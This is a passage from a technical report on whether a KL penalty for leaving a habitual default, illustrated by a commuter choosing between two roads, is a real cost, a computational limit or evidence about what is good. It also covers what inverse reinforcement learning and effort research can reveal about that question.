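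If the penalty reflects a limit on computation, an assistant without that limit has no reason to keep the penalty in its objective. A navigation program can compare two roads exactly. If it drives the commuter by B every day, her welfare rises from 0.90 to the full 2.00, with no penalty subtracted. The program still needs the penalty to infer her reward, but after that it should maximise reward alone.

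An assistant that kept the penalty would reproduce her errors along with her preferences. In the four-room building, it would lead her into the wrong room. Piray and Daw describe another failure, in a task where every action at one place leads to +10 or −10 with equal chances. Their method treats the outcome as something the person can control, so it overrates that place and chooses it over a better one. They predict that people will either make this mistake or fall back on slower planning, but they knew of no experiment that had tested this. An assistant that could calculate the odds would not help her by making the same mistake.

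Assistants also have limits, and one might need its own shortcut for a large enough problem. It should then choose a default and a λ that suit its hardware and the problem, rather than copy the commuter's, which reflect the precision of her neurons and the trips she happens to have made.

Her limit still matters whenever she has to do the thinking herself. A twenty-page comparison of the two roads, for example, would not help someone who lacks the capacity to read it.

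### When attention spent here is lost elsewhere

Critics can accept all this and still say that thinking has a cost. If her capacity is limited, whatever she uses on the route is not available for anything else. The psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues built a theory of mental effort on this idea. *When do we experience effort?* quotes their view that felt effort is a measurement of the costs of continuing a task, "especially the opportunity cost". *Feeling the force*, a study of brain activity during a simulated workday, explains that on their theory a tired person is giving up other things her mind could be doing, even if only daydreaming, and has not used up any finite resource.

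Suppose the commuter also makes a second decision each morning, at work, with the same structure. By habit she takes one option nine times in ten, and the other option is better by 2 units. She has 0.82 nats to divide between the two decisions, and she does best by dividing them equally.

| | Better road | Better option at work | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She divides her capacity equally | 45% | 45% | 1.80 |
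| A campaign gets her to think harder about the road | 60% | 22% | 1.65 |
| An assistant takes over the road | 100% | 62% | 3.25 |

The campaign makes her 0.30 better off on her commute but 0.46 worse off at work, so she is worse off overall even though no resource has been used up. When the assistant takes over the road, the same scarcity helps her. She gains 1.10 on the commute and, because she no longer has to think about it, another 0.35 at work.

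Economists have studied the same rivalry in financial markets. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, cite a model by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque in which trouble spreads from one market to another because investors with a fixed capacity move their attention to the distressed market and neglect the healthy one. If investors instead faced a constant cost per unit of information, the two markets would be independent, so the opportunity cost comes from the fixed capacity. Maćkowiak and colleagues doubt that this capacity is completely fixed, however, and find it more realistic that people choose how much information to process, at a cost that may rise as they tire or give up more valuable uses of their time.

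The size of the opportunity cost depends on what a nat would be worth in its best other use. Call this value μ (mu). For small changes that she thinks through herself, the normative share is then

φ = μ / λ

If she has divided her capacity well among many decisions, a nat is worth the same in each, so μ equals λ and φ is 1. If the capacity would otherwise go unused, or can be used only for choosing routes, μ and φ are both 0. Fatigue can raise μ even when nothing else needs her attention then. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes that the brain's units for effortful processing weaken with long use and overloading. If so, hard thinking in the morning leaves less capacity for the afternoon.

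Time is the easiest part of this cost to quantify. In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) model the time a choice takes as a fixed delay plus an amount proportional to its KL divergence from the default. They tested the idea only on simulated agents and set the time per nat arbitrarily. Lai and Gershman's data are consistent with the idea, since people with more complex policies took longer to respond (correlations between 0.51 and 0.67), though those responses took at most two seconds.

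Suppose B's advantage of 2 units is ten minutes saved on the road. One unit is then worth five minutes, so with a λ of 1 the penalty for each nat is equivalent to five minutes of her time. If a nat took ten seconds of thought, and those seconds were worth as much as seconds spent driving, lost time would account for only about 3% of the penalty. φ would be close to 1 only if thinking about the route displaced something much more valuable than the time it takes.

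An assistant that asks the commuter to read a comparison of the two roads should therefore subtract the value of whatever the reading displaces.

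## The view that habit is evidence about what is good

The cost and limit readings both assume that route B is better by 2 units. But the commuter may have avoided B for years because it ices over in winter, and a reward estimate built from maps and average speeds could miss that. On this third view, her habit is evidence about which road is good, and the penalty gives that evidence some weight.

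### Reward as evidence

*Planning as inference* treats the question of what to do as though it were a question about what is true. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) traces the approach back to at least 2003. Levine (2018), in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets it up by attaching to each action an imaginary observation that the action was "optimal". The observation has probability exp(r), so rewards must be zero or less. Only the difference between the commuter's rewards matters, so B can have a reward of 0 and A a reward of −2. With λ = 1, the observation is then certain after B and has a probability of 0.135 after A. Given that she acted optimally, Bayes' rule puts the probability that she took B at

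0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.135) = 0.45

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Habit sets the odds on B at 1 to 9, and reward multiplies them by exp(2), or 7.4, giving 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45%. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this case for AI language models, which developers often train with the same penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, they treat the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence for updating it. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) applies the idea to behaviour, with habitual action as the prior and goal-directed action as the posterior.

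Suppose the commuter's probabilities are beliefs about the roads. Before she thinks about today's trip, she gives B one chance in ten of being the better road. She then considers evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if B is better, which makes her 45% sure that it is. On this reading, λ measures how unreliable her evidence is. If λ were 2, the same 2 units would multiply the odds that B is better by only 2.7.

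She might now have an assistant with a year of journey times for both roads, including winter. If these records are 1,000 times as likely when B is better as when it isn't, the odds that B is better rise to 821 to 1. The assistant should then move her to B for every trip. Her policy would be 2.30 nats from her default, but no cost would remain. The habit affected only the starting odds, so φ is 0.

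The advice is quite different without decisive evidence. If choosing the right road is worth the same whether it is A or B, someone who thinks B has a 45% chance of being the right road should always take A. If her beliefs are accurate, she would then be right on 55% of mornings, compared with about 50% if she took B at random on 45% of them. So an assistant that knows no more than she does would leave her choices unchanged if the penalty is a cost, always choose B if it is a limit on thinking, and always choose A if it is a belief.

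This also means that the belief reading needs a further explanation of why she mixes the two roads. She might still be learning which is better. Thompson sampling, in which you choose each option with the probability you assign to its being the best, is a good way to find out.

### Why the formula is not enough

A habit can serve as the prior in Bayes' rule without being a belief. Levine states that the prior in his model is not the probability that an action is optimal, "but simply the prior probability of actions". He also shows that a modeller can move this prior into the reward. A commuter with an even prior who gets an extra 2.2 units of reward from A would make exactly the same choices as one with the habit, but she would be choosing A out of preference.

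The likelihood is also open to challenge. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, object that an exponential of reward ignores what the agent is uncertain about. They describe a row of places with an unknown prize at the far end, worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step toward it carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. The sensible plan is to walk to the end once and find out. An algorithm based on exponentiated reward in effect tosses a coin at each step, so with 20 places it needs about a million attempts to reach the end. It gives up partway nearly every time, which is never the best plan, whichever prize is waiting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the whole framework as "computation, not statistical inference".

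The mathematics is therefore consistent with reading habit as evidence about what is good, but it does not support that reading. Supporting it would require some reason to think that habitual actions really do tend to be good.

### How a default can hold knowledge

In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) built defaults that acquire such knowledge. They trained simulated agents on the regularised objective and trained the default policy alongside them, but hid part of the situation from the default. In one task, a four-legged walker had to reach a moving target. The agent knew where the target was, but the default received only information about the walker's own body, such as its joint angles. The default therefore learned what the agent did on average across all targets, which was mostly how to walk.

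Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the best default of this kind, meaning the one with the smallest average divergence from the agent's behaviour:

π0(a|x) = Σ p(w|x) · π_w(a|x)

Here w is the task, x is the information available to the default, and π_w is the policy the agent has learned for task w. The default is a mixture of the policies for all the tasks, weighted by how likely each task is given x. Tirumala and colleagues describe it as sensible behaviour when the task is unknown.

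The commuter's habit could have formed in the same way. Suppose she used to check the weather and the roadworks each morning, and road A was the right choice nine times in ten. Her default then reflects how often each road is best on an ordinary morning. This information is useful to an assistant whose reward model has no data on ice, but it adds nothing for an assistant that can see the ice.

The experiments fit this account. A learned default sped up learning considerably when rewards were rare and the body was hard to control, but had little or no effect when feedback was frequent or the body was simple. It also helped with new tasks, especially when they resembled the old one. The divergence between agent and default was low while the walker ran between targets and rose sharply near each target, where it had to stop and turn. These peaks occurred when the hidden information mattered,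 which does not imply that the walker was making any special effort.

In another set of tasks, agents had 648 possible actions for moving through three-dimensional mazes and other scenes. Even a default that observed nothing was useful, because it learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. The benefit disappeared when the agents chose from a short, hand-picked list of actions instead, probably because the list already contained the same knowledge.

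All of these defaults were informative by design, since they copied an agent that was learning from reward. A person's habits may have formed in ways that depend less on what is good for them.

### Guarding against a wrong model

Even without knowing why she has a habit, someone might stay close to it because she doesn't trust her estimate of the rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that maximising the regularised objective is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary:

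max over π, min over C: Σ π(a) · [ r(a) − C(a) ] + Σ π0(a) · exp( C(a)/λ )

The person chooses a policy, and the adversary responds by subtracting a penalty C(a) from the reward of each action. The second sum is what the adversary loses by imposing these penalties. Each action's term in that sum grows exponentially with its penalty but is small if the action has a low default probability, so the adversary can do the most harm to someone who relies on an unfamiliar action.

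When λ is 1, the adversary's best charge is ln(π(a)/π0(a)). At the commuter's predicted policy, this is 1.51 for B and −0.49 for A, where the negative charge adds to her reward. Both roads then have a net reward of 0.49. Ortega and Lee show that net rewards are always equal at the best policy, so the person is indifferent between her options and the adversary has nothing left to exploit. Mixing the roads protects the commuter, because if she took B every time, the charge on it would rise to 2.30 and her net reward would be −0.30.

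The adversary's imaginary charges represent possible errors in the reward estimates, and it is reasonable to fear larger errors for a road she seldom drives. But this is a reason for caution only for whoever relies on the estimates. An assistant should therefore set λ according to its own confidence in them, and it can drop the penalty once it has measured both roads properly.

A different penalty may also suit an agent with ample computing power. Grau-Moya and colleagues put two KL terms in one objective. The first is the usual penalty for leaving the default, which represents limited deliberation. The second measures how far a pessimistic view of the world departs from the agent's best beliefs, which represents the agent's distrust of its own model. An agent with ample computing power can drop the first term and keep the second.

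For example, suppose an assistant thinks B is equally likely to be better than A by 5 units or worse by 1. The average is 2, so an ordinary expected-reward calculation favours B. With a weight of 1 on the second term, the assistant instead values B at

−ln( ½ · exp(−5) + ½ · exp(1) ) = −0.31

relative to A, and chooses A. The commuter's habit appears nowhere in this calculation. Distrust of a model is a reason to stay with her habit only if her habitual choices are also the ones whose rewards are better known.

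### Human play as an anchor

The game-playing algorithm piKL uses the penalty as a statistical device. Jacob and colleagues call its default an *anchor policy*, because the aim is to keep a search algorithm's moves close to human ones. In Diplomacy, where all seven players move at once, piKL chooses a move as follows:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. The same network supplies the anchor probabilities.
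2. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions are.
3. The algorithm simulates many rounds of the current turn. In each round, every player favours actions that have done well against the others' choices so far, with a pull toward the anchor set by λ.
4. The algorithm averages each player's policies over the rounds and plays from the average.

In Diplomacy, piKL predicted people about as well as pure imitation did when λ was 0.1. Reducing λ to 0.001 made it play better but predict less accurately. Even then, it predicted human moves about 6% better than search without a penalty and scored about 5% higher, so a slight pull toward human play was an advantage in itself. Diplomacy depends on cooperation, and a player gains from moves that others can understand. In chess, the pull that predicted best was weaker for stronger players, as expected if they plan more and rely less on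 routine.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then separated the model of other players from the agent's own objective in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, assumes that each player's λ could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the opening turn, it chooses its own moves with the lowest of these values. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14%. An agent trained without human data averaged 13%. An assistant could likewise use a substantial penalty in its model of the person and almost none in its own objective. Researchers have since trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft with a piKL model of its user.

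There is still a case for keeping a little of the penalty. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied Hanabi, a card game in which the players form one team. They also used a smaller λ for training their agent than for modelling people, but they kept some penalty because an agent that practises with an imperfect model of a person can learn odd moves that succeed only with that model. They argue that when estimated values are close, it is better to do what people tend to do. The resulting agent did better than human experts when paired with a varied group of players. Their argument depends on errors in the model of people, so it would not apply if that model were perfect.

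### Stale evidence

A habit can persist after the facts that made it sensible have changed. *The Law of Recency* gives the example of someone who drives to their old home after moving house. Similarly, if a bypass opened on route B last month, the commuter's nine trips in ten by route A reflect conditions before it opened.

Other habits were never reliable evidence of what is good. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people repeat what has been rewarded (the law of effect) and what they have done before, rewarded or not (the law of exercise). *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports support for both laws. People tended to choose what they had chosen often, whatever its reward value, although reward had the larger effect.

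*Everything is connected* describes a model of pure repetition, in which a habit gains one count each time a person acts on it, whatever the outcome. If the commuter starts with nine counts for A and one for B, ten more trips by A move the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. She learned nothing about B from those trips, but an assistant that read her habit as evidence would infer that she had become twice as sure that A is better.

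Since reward does shape habits, the assistant should discount this evidence without ignoring it. A simple method is to raise the habitual odds to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, the commuter's habit leaves B with a 45% chance of being the better road. With a power of 1/2, the odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 and the chance is 71%. With a power of 0, it is 88%. The right power depends on when she last tried B, whether the roads have changed since, and whether she would have noticed if B had become better.

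### Evidence counted twice

An assistant can also give a habit too much weight by counting it twice. Suppose it ignores her default when it infers her reward. From her 45% chance of choosing B, it concludes that A is better by 0.2 units, which already includes the full effect of her habit. If it then adds a penalty for leaving the default, it multiplies the odds of B by 1/9 again and predicts that she will choose B only 8% of the time. If it instead accounts for her default when it infers the reward, it can then add the penalty and count the habit only once.

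The assistant can also make the opposite error and count the same evidence twice. If the commuter's evidence for B was a traffic report, and the assistant starts from her 45% and applies that report again, it arrives at 86%. She could make this error herself, because in models such as Piray and Daw's the default follows her recent choices. Once 45% had become her new habit, rereading the report would take her to 86%. If 86% then became her habit, rereading it again would take her to 98% without any new evidence.

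Double counting is harder to spot when the assistant learned its reward model from many drivers' choices. If those drivers avoided route B because of the ice, the ice has already lowered the model's estimate for B, and penalising a departure from the commuter's habit would count it twice. The assistant should use her habit only as evidence of things its reward model leaves out, such as a steep driveway at her end of route B.

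## Whether choices alone can tell the readings apart

An assistant that watches the commuter's trips has to work out whether her pull toward route A is a habit or a taste, because a taste for A belongs in her reward. It also has to work out whether leaving a habit makes her worse off, which depends on φ. Her choices can help answer the first question if the assistant makes further assumptions, but they carry no information about the second.

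### How a habit passes for a taste

We can split the logarithm in the KL penalty and regroup the terms:

E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) · [ r(a) + λ · ln π0(a) ] + λ · H(π)

The right-hand side describes a person with no habit. Her reward for each action is r + λ · ln π0, and the entropy term acts like a KL penalty with an even default, apart from a constant. With λ = 1, the commuter's new reward is 0 + ln 0.9 = −0.11 for A and 2 + ln 0.1 = −0.30 for B. Someone with these rewards and no habit would take B with probability

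exp(−0.30) / ( exp(−0.11) + exp(−0.30) ) = 0.45

which is what the commuter does. An assistant that assumes she has no habit therefore concludes that A is better for her by 0.2 units, and more trips under the same conditions will never correct it. If it then drove her by A every day, her welfare would fall from 0.90 to 0 if φ is 0, and from 0.49 to −0.11 if φ is 1.

The same move works on any behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices. They point out that an analyst can always make the model fit perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. The largest published application of these methods they know of is a Google Maps model of drivers' route preferences, which is close to the commuter's case. The model has 360 million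 parameters and uses data from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Unless such a model has a separate term for habit, it will count drivers' habit of taking familiar roads as a preference for those roads.

### Changing the stakes

The assistant can learn more if the advantage of B varies. Suppose, as before, that 2 units are worth ten minutes, and that roadworks and traffic change how many minutes B saves. If her default stays the same throughout, the model predicts:

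| Minutes saved by B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips by B | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Log-odds of B | −2.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The log-odds form a straight line. Its slope, 0.2 per minute, shows how strongly time savings move her, which gives λ in minutes. Its intercept, −2.2, shows how strongly she leans toward A when B saves no time. The line crosses zero at 11 minutes, so B has to save that much time to offset her pull toward A and make her equally likely to take either road.

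A straight line is also evidence of a fixed penalty per nat, because a strict limit on nats would keep her at 45% whenever B saved time. But the line would not show that the penalty is a real loss to her. In Piray and Daw's account of planning, λ depends on the precision of neurons, so it could produce the same line without any such loss.

The intercept also doesn't have to be a habit. If A runs along a river and she enjoys the view as much as she would enjoy saving 11 minutes, her choices will produce exactly the same table. Her history might help distinguish the two, since a habit should weaken after a few months away from A and a taste for the view should not. But people who like A tend to have a long history of taking it, and people also grow fond of what they do often, so the comparison is informative mainly when something outside her control, such as a closed bridge, has changed her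 history.

### Inattention that looks like a switching cost

The commuter might have no taste for A and no difficulty in changing roads, but not check the traffic closely. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Matějka and McKay in which a person first decides how much information to acquire about her options, at a cost measured by entropy, and then chooses. Her choice probabilities have the same form as under a KL penalty. The default is how often she takes each option on average, before she has learned anything about the present case.

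That model covers a single decision, and Rawat and Rust note that a full treatment of repeated choices would have to track her beliefs over time. Applying it to one morning at a time is enough to show the problem. Suppose that either road may be the better one by 2 units, and that on 90% of mornings the better road is the same as the day before. With λ = 1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Her choice on any given day is right with probability exp(2)/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.88.
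2. Before checking anything today, she therefore believes that yesterday's road is still the better one with probability 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or 0.80.
3. Given that belief, the best amount of checking leads her to repeat yesterday's choice on 90% of mornings.
4. When the other road has become better, she switches only 45% of the time.

Changing roads costs her nothing. But an analyst who knew which road was better each day, and assumed that she knew it too, would find odds of 9 to 1 against switching that the rewards did not explain. The analyst would naturally conclude that switching costs her 2.2 units, or 11 minutes.

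The two explanations make different predictions if conditions become less stable. If yesterday's traffic were no guide to today's, the inattentive commuter would stop repeating her past choices, while someone with a real switching cost would still tend to repeat them. A free display of journey times would also remove the inertia if inattention caused it. But neither test would show whether paying attention is unpleasant or people only have a limited capacity for it, so φ for the cost of attention would still be unknown.

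### Why φ leaves no trace

Since φ affects the commuter's welfare but not her choices, any record of her trips is equally probable whatever the value of φ. By Bayes' rule, an assistant that starts with even odds between φ = 0 and φ = 1 will still have even odds after ten thousand trips, however much the stakes vary. Goldin and Reck reach an analogous conclusion for default options.

Her choices could still change the assistant's estimate of φ indirectly. If the assistant believed from the start that strong habits are usually the ones that hurt to break, a high estimate of λ would raise it. But the connection would come entirely from that belief, which the assistant cannot test using the trips.

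A more serious objection is that she might make choices about the penalty itself. Suppose a company offers her a self-driving car that takes B every day and spares her the whole penalty. She would gain 1.10 if φ is 0 and 1.51 if φ is 1. If she were willing to pay 1.3 for the car, φ would seem to be at least about one half. But her choice is evidence about φ only if she knows how much worse off her habit makes her and feels no pull toward driving herself when she chooses. If she refuses to pay even 1.0, the assistant has to decide whether the car is worth less to her than it estimated or whether she has a second habit, with its own φ.

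On another reading, the penalty is fully real even though leaving a habit has no cost. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose what is best for them, but the value of each option varies from day to day for reasons the analyst can't see. On some mornings, for instance, the commuter may have a parcel to drop off on route A. If these hidden reasons follow an extreme value distribution, her choices take exactly the same form as in the KL model, and the entropy term is the average value of the hidden reasons behind her choices.

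If her average lean toward A is also a taste, she gets 0.49 by choosing freely and −0.30 by always taking B, the same as in the KL model with φ = 1. Always taking B would hurt her because A really is better on some mornings. An assistant that could ask about the parcel would do better than one that fixed a single route for her.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The trouble with φ is a special case of a more general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns any reward function into a policy. Even if an observer knows the person's policy π perfectly, every pair for which p(R) = π is consistent with it. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such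 planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Three extreme pairs show how little the behaviour rules out:

- **Indifferent:** she wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour whatever the reward is.
- **Perfectly rational:** she gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else.
- **Perfectly anti-rational:** she gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the worst action.

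An assistant that can't rule out any reward can't protect the person from large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure these losses by *regret*, the reward a policy gives up compared with the best policy. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that every policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. Suppose each road's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. The worst case is to take the wrong road every time when one is worth 1 and the other −1, for a regret of 2 per trip. The assistant can limit its regret to an average of 1 per trip by tossing a coin each morning, but no policy guarantees less. This bound assumes that every reward is possible, so an assistant with good reasons to rule some out can do better.

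Scientists' usual preference for the simplest theory that fits does not reliably favour the sensible pair, because the three extreme pairs are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the policy, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each extreme pair comes close to this minimum, since it takes only a few extra lines of code once we have the policy.

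Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish even what a person wants from its exact opposite.

These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which most can. Measuring complexity by running time as well as program length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

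Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the extreme ones. It would have to state, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what is rational, so the account would contain many choices that the behaviour does not determine. The practical problem does not depend on this argument, because even if the sensible account were as simple as the others, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

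### What survives when the planner is KL-regularised

Assuming that the planner is KL-regularised removes much of this freedom. With a positive λ, more reward always makes an action more likely, which excludes the planner that seeks the lowest reward. If the assistant also knows λ and the default, it can infer a unique difference in reward from a one-step choice.

Without the default, though, the reward remains wide open. With λ = 1, each row of this table predicts that the commuter takes B on 45% of trips:

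| Habitual share of B | B's reward minus A's | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.0 | She is better off with B, but habit favours A |
| 45% | 0 | She is indifferent and follows her habit |
| 50% | −0.2 | She has no habit and slightly prefers A |
| 86% | −2.0 | She is better off with A, but habit favours B |

The second row is Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent pair in another form. The last row reverses her preference without an anti-rational planner. An assistant can use older records of her trips to narrow the options, but only if it assumes that the records show her default and not an earlier set of rewards.

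Once r, λ and π0 are settled, φ is the only unknown. The commuter could want r and plan imperfectly (φ = 0), or want r minus the penalty and plan perfectly (φ = 1). She would make the same choices either way. The possible losses are smaller than in the general theorem, however. Leaving her alone when φ is 0 forgoes 1.10 units a trip, and moving her entirely to B when φ is 1 leaves her 0.80 units worse off. In neither case is the assistant wrong about which road has the higher reward.

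### What a second environment adds

When decisions have later consequences, even an assistant that knows λ and the default faces another ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how large it is. They use an even default, but with the regrouping above their formula extends to any known one:

r(s, a) = λ · ln( π(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

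Here s is the present situation, T gives the probability of each next situation s′, and γ is the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to rewards one step later. The function v gives the value of being in each situation. By the theorem, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed policy whatever v we choose. Behaviour therefore leaves one number undetermined for each situation, because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the situations it leads to.

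Suppose that taking B also gets the commuter to the car park in time for a space near the exit, which saves her time in the evening. After allowing for her habit, the assistant infers from her 45% that B's total advantage is 2 units, but it can't tell how much of this comes in the morning. Now suppose she has a less patient neighbour with the same habit, rewards and λ. She gives the evening benefit a weight of 0.9, while he gives it 0.5, and he takes B on 35% of trips, which implies a total advantage of 1.6. With d for the morning benefit and F for the evening one,

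d + 0.9 · F = 2.0 and d + 0.5 · F = 1.6

so F is 1 and d is 1.1. The assistant could also learn d by watching her on days when she has a reserved space whichever way she drives.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. Two policies from people with the same rewards but different discount factors or environments determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two cases differ enough. They warn that the answer is unreliable when the cases are too similar. With weights of 0.90 and 0.89, for instance, any error in the measured gap between the totals would be multiplied by a hundred in the estimate of F.

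This result separates present rewards from future ones, but not habit from taste. If the assistant doesn't know the default, and the default is the same in both environments, the method recovers the sum r + λ · ln π0. If the default adapts to each environment, that sum differs between them and the theorem no longer applies. A new environment or discount factor changes which policy is best under the regularised objective, but φ is not part of that objective, so neither policy depends on it.

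Collecting more data doesn't help with this either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study models that measure entropy relative to a fixed reference, which can serve as a default. They show that for rewards built from a list of known features, the squared error of the estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But they weight the error by how sharply the fit worsens as each part of the estimate changes. Changing φ does not worsen the fit, so errors in φ would get zero weight and the guarantee would not limit them.

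### Estimating limits from behaviour

Researchers have had some success in inferring a person's cognitive limits from their behaviour, at least in simulation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models drivers who plan using only some of the objects around them. Each driver weighs the usefulness of a simplified picture of the road against the number of objects in it, and is also biased toward noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object. The aim is to infer those biases from how the person drives.

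In a small grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and observed 125 trips by each. They recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less accurately, because hitting one is penalised so heavily that drivers tend to notice parked cars whatever their bias. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real roads, with about 12 minutes of driving from each driver.

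They then tested what happens if an observer assumes full attention and explains all of a driver's behaviour by reward. A simulated driver who tended to overlook ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. The standard method, which could add a bonus for driving on ice, produced a driver who mostly crossed only the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A limit on attention can therefore leave patterns that a simple preference does not reproduce. But the researchers allowed only two kinds of bonus. Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward that could vary freely with every position and move could match how often the driver makes each move at each position, though it might predict badly on a new road.

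Memory limits can produce similar patterns. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (*More Than Irrational*, 2025) simulated people in a T-shaped maze who had to look at an object, remember it and then turn toward the matching one. At every step, they had a fixed chance of forgetting what they had seen. When that chance was 70%, they went back to check, and when it was 100%, they guessed without looking. An observer that knew the maze and the form of the memory model could estimate the chance of forgetting with an average error of about 0.01 after 100 steps.

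An assistant built on these estimates learned not to interrupt people with good memories, to remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful people which way to go. Its objective included the person's success and a penalty for interrupting, but not the effort of remembering, so in this report's terms its designers set φ to 0 before it observed anyone.

Both studies assume that the observer already knows the reward, and Banerjee and colleagues leave joint inference of reward and bias to future work. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, take on an unknown reward, in cases where the person is still discovering what they like. They prove results for two kinds of learner:

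- **A learner whose average shortfall from the best action fades to zero.** An observer can work out which action is best, for example by assuming that it is whatever the learner did last. But no method can guarantee to recover how much better it is.
- **A learner who chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward.** If those estimates converge on the truth, an observer can recover the size of the rewards from how often the learner takes each action, given the strength of that relationship and the sum of the rewards.

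The results differ because mistakes are informative. If the commuter always took B, an assistant would learn only that she prefers it, whereas her 45% also gives some evidence of how strong her preference is. But the second result depends on knowing the form of the mistakes, and its formula has no term for habit. An assistant that applied it to the commuter would again conclude that A is better by 0.2 units.

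Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, estimated preferences and biases together for people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to immediate rewards. They had to decide in advance that short-sightedness was a flaw in the planner and not something the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a decision a *normative assumption*. An assistant that estimates the commuter's habit needs one too, because even accurate estimates of λ and π0 don't determine how much of the penalty counts as a loss to her.

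### Looking inside the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that how someone reaches a choice may reveal a motive that the choice alone does not. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If we could read the program she was following, we could see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour.

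Reading the program helps only if we know what its parts stand for, and the variables in a brain are not labelled. Suppose a scanner found a signal that grew with the commuter's divergence from her default. The signal might reflect something she dislikes, or it might be a step in a calculation she never notices. To tell which, researchers would need to connect the signal to something else, such as what she reports feeling or what she will give up to avoid it.

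## Whether leaving a habit is felt as costly

Psychologists test whether mental effort is a cost to people mainly by seeing what they will give up to avoid it and by asking them how it feels. Both kinds of evidence suggest that effort is often unpleasant, which gives some support to the cost reading. But nearly all the experiments compare hard tasks with easy ones, and leaving a habit need not be hard. The commuter does nothing difficult by turning left instead of right. Following a routine can also be hard, as when a nurse finds a regular night shift exhausting.

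### Giving up money to avoid a harder task

Much of this research uses the *N-back task*. A person watches a stream of letters and indicates whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. At 1-back, they compare each letter with the previous one. At 3-back, they have to keep the last three letters in mind, in order, and update them with each new letter.

In *effort discounting*, people try several levels of a task and then choose between repeating a hard level for more money and an easy level for less. The experimenter adjusts the smaller payment until the person has no preference. Someone with no preference between doing 1-back for $1.40 and 3-back for $2 in effect values avoiding the harder task at 60 cents.

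*Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews evidence that people rate higher levels of the N-back task as more effortful, usually pick the lower level when they have a choice, and will give up money or even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest levels. One experiment compared the wages people wanted for slightly different versions of the task and found that resisting distracting letters was one of the more costly parts.

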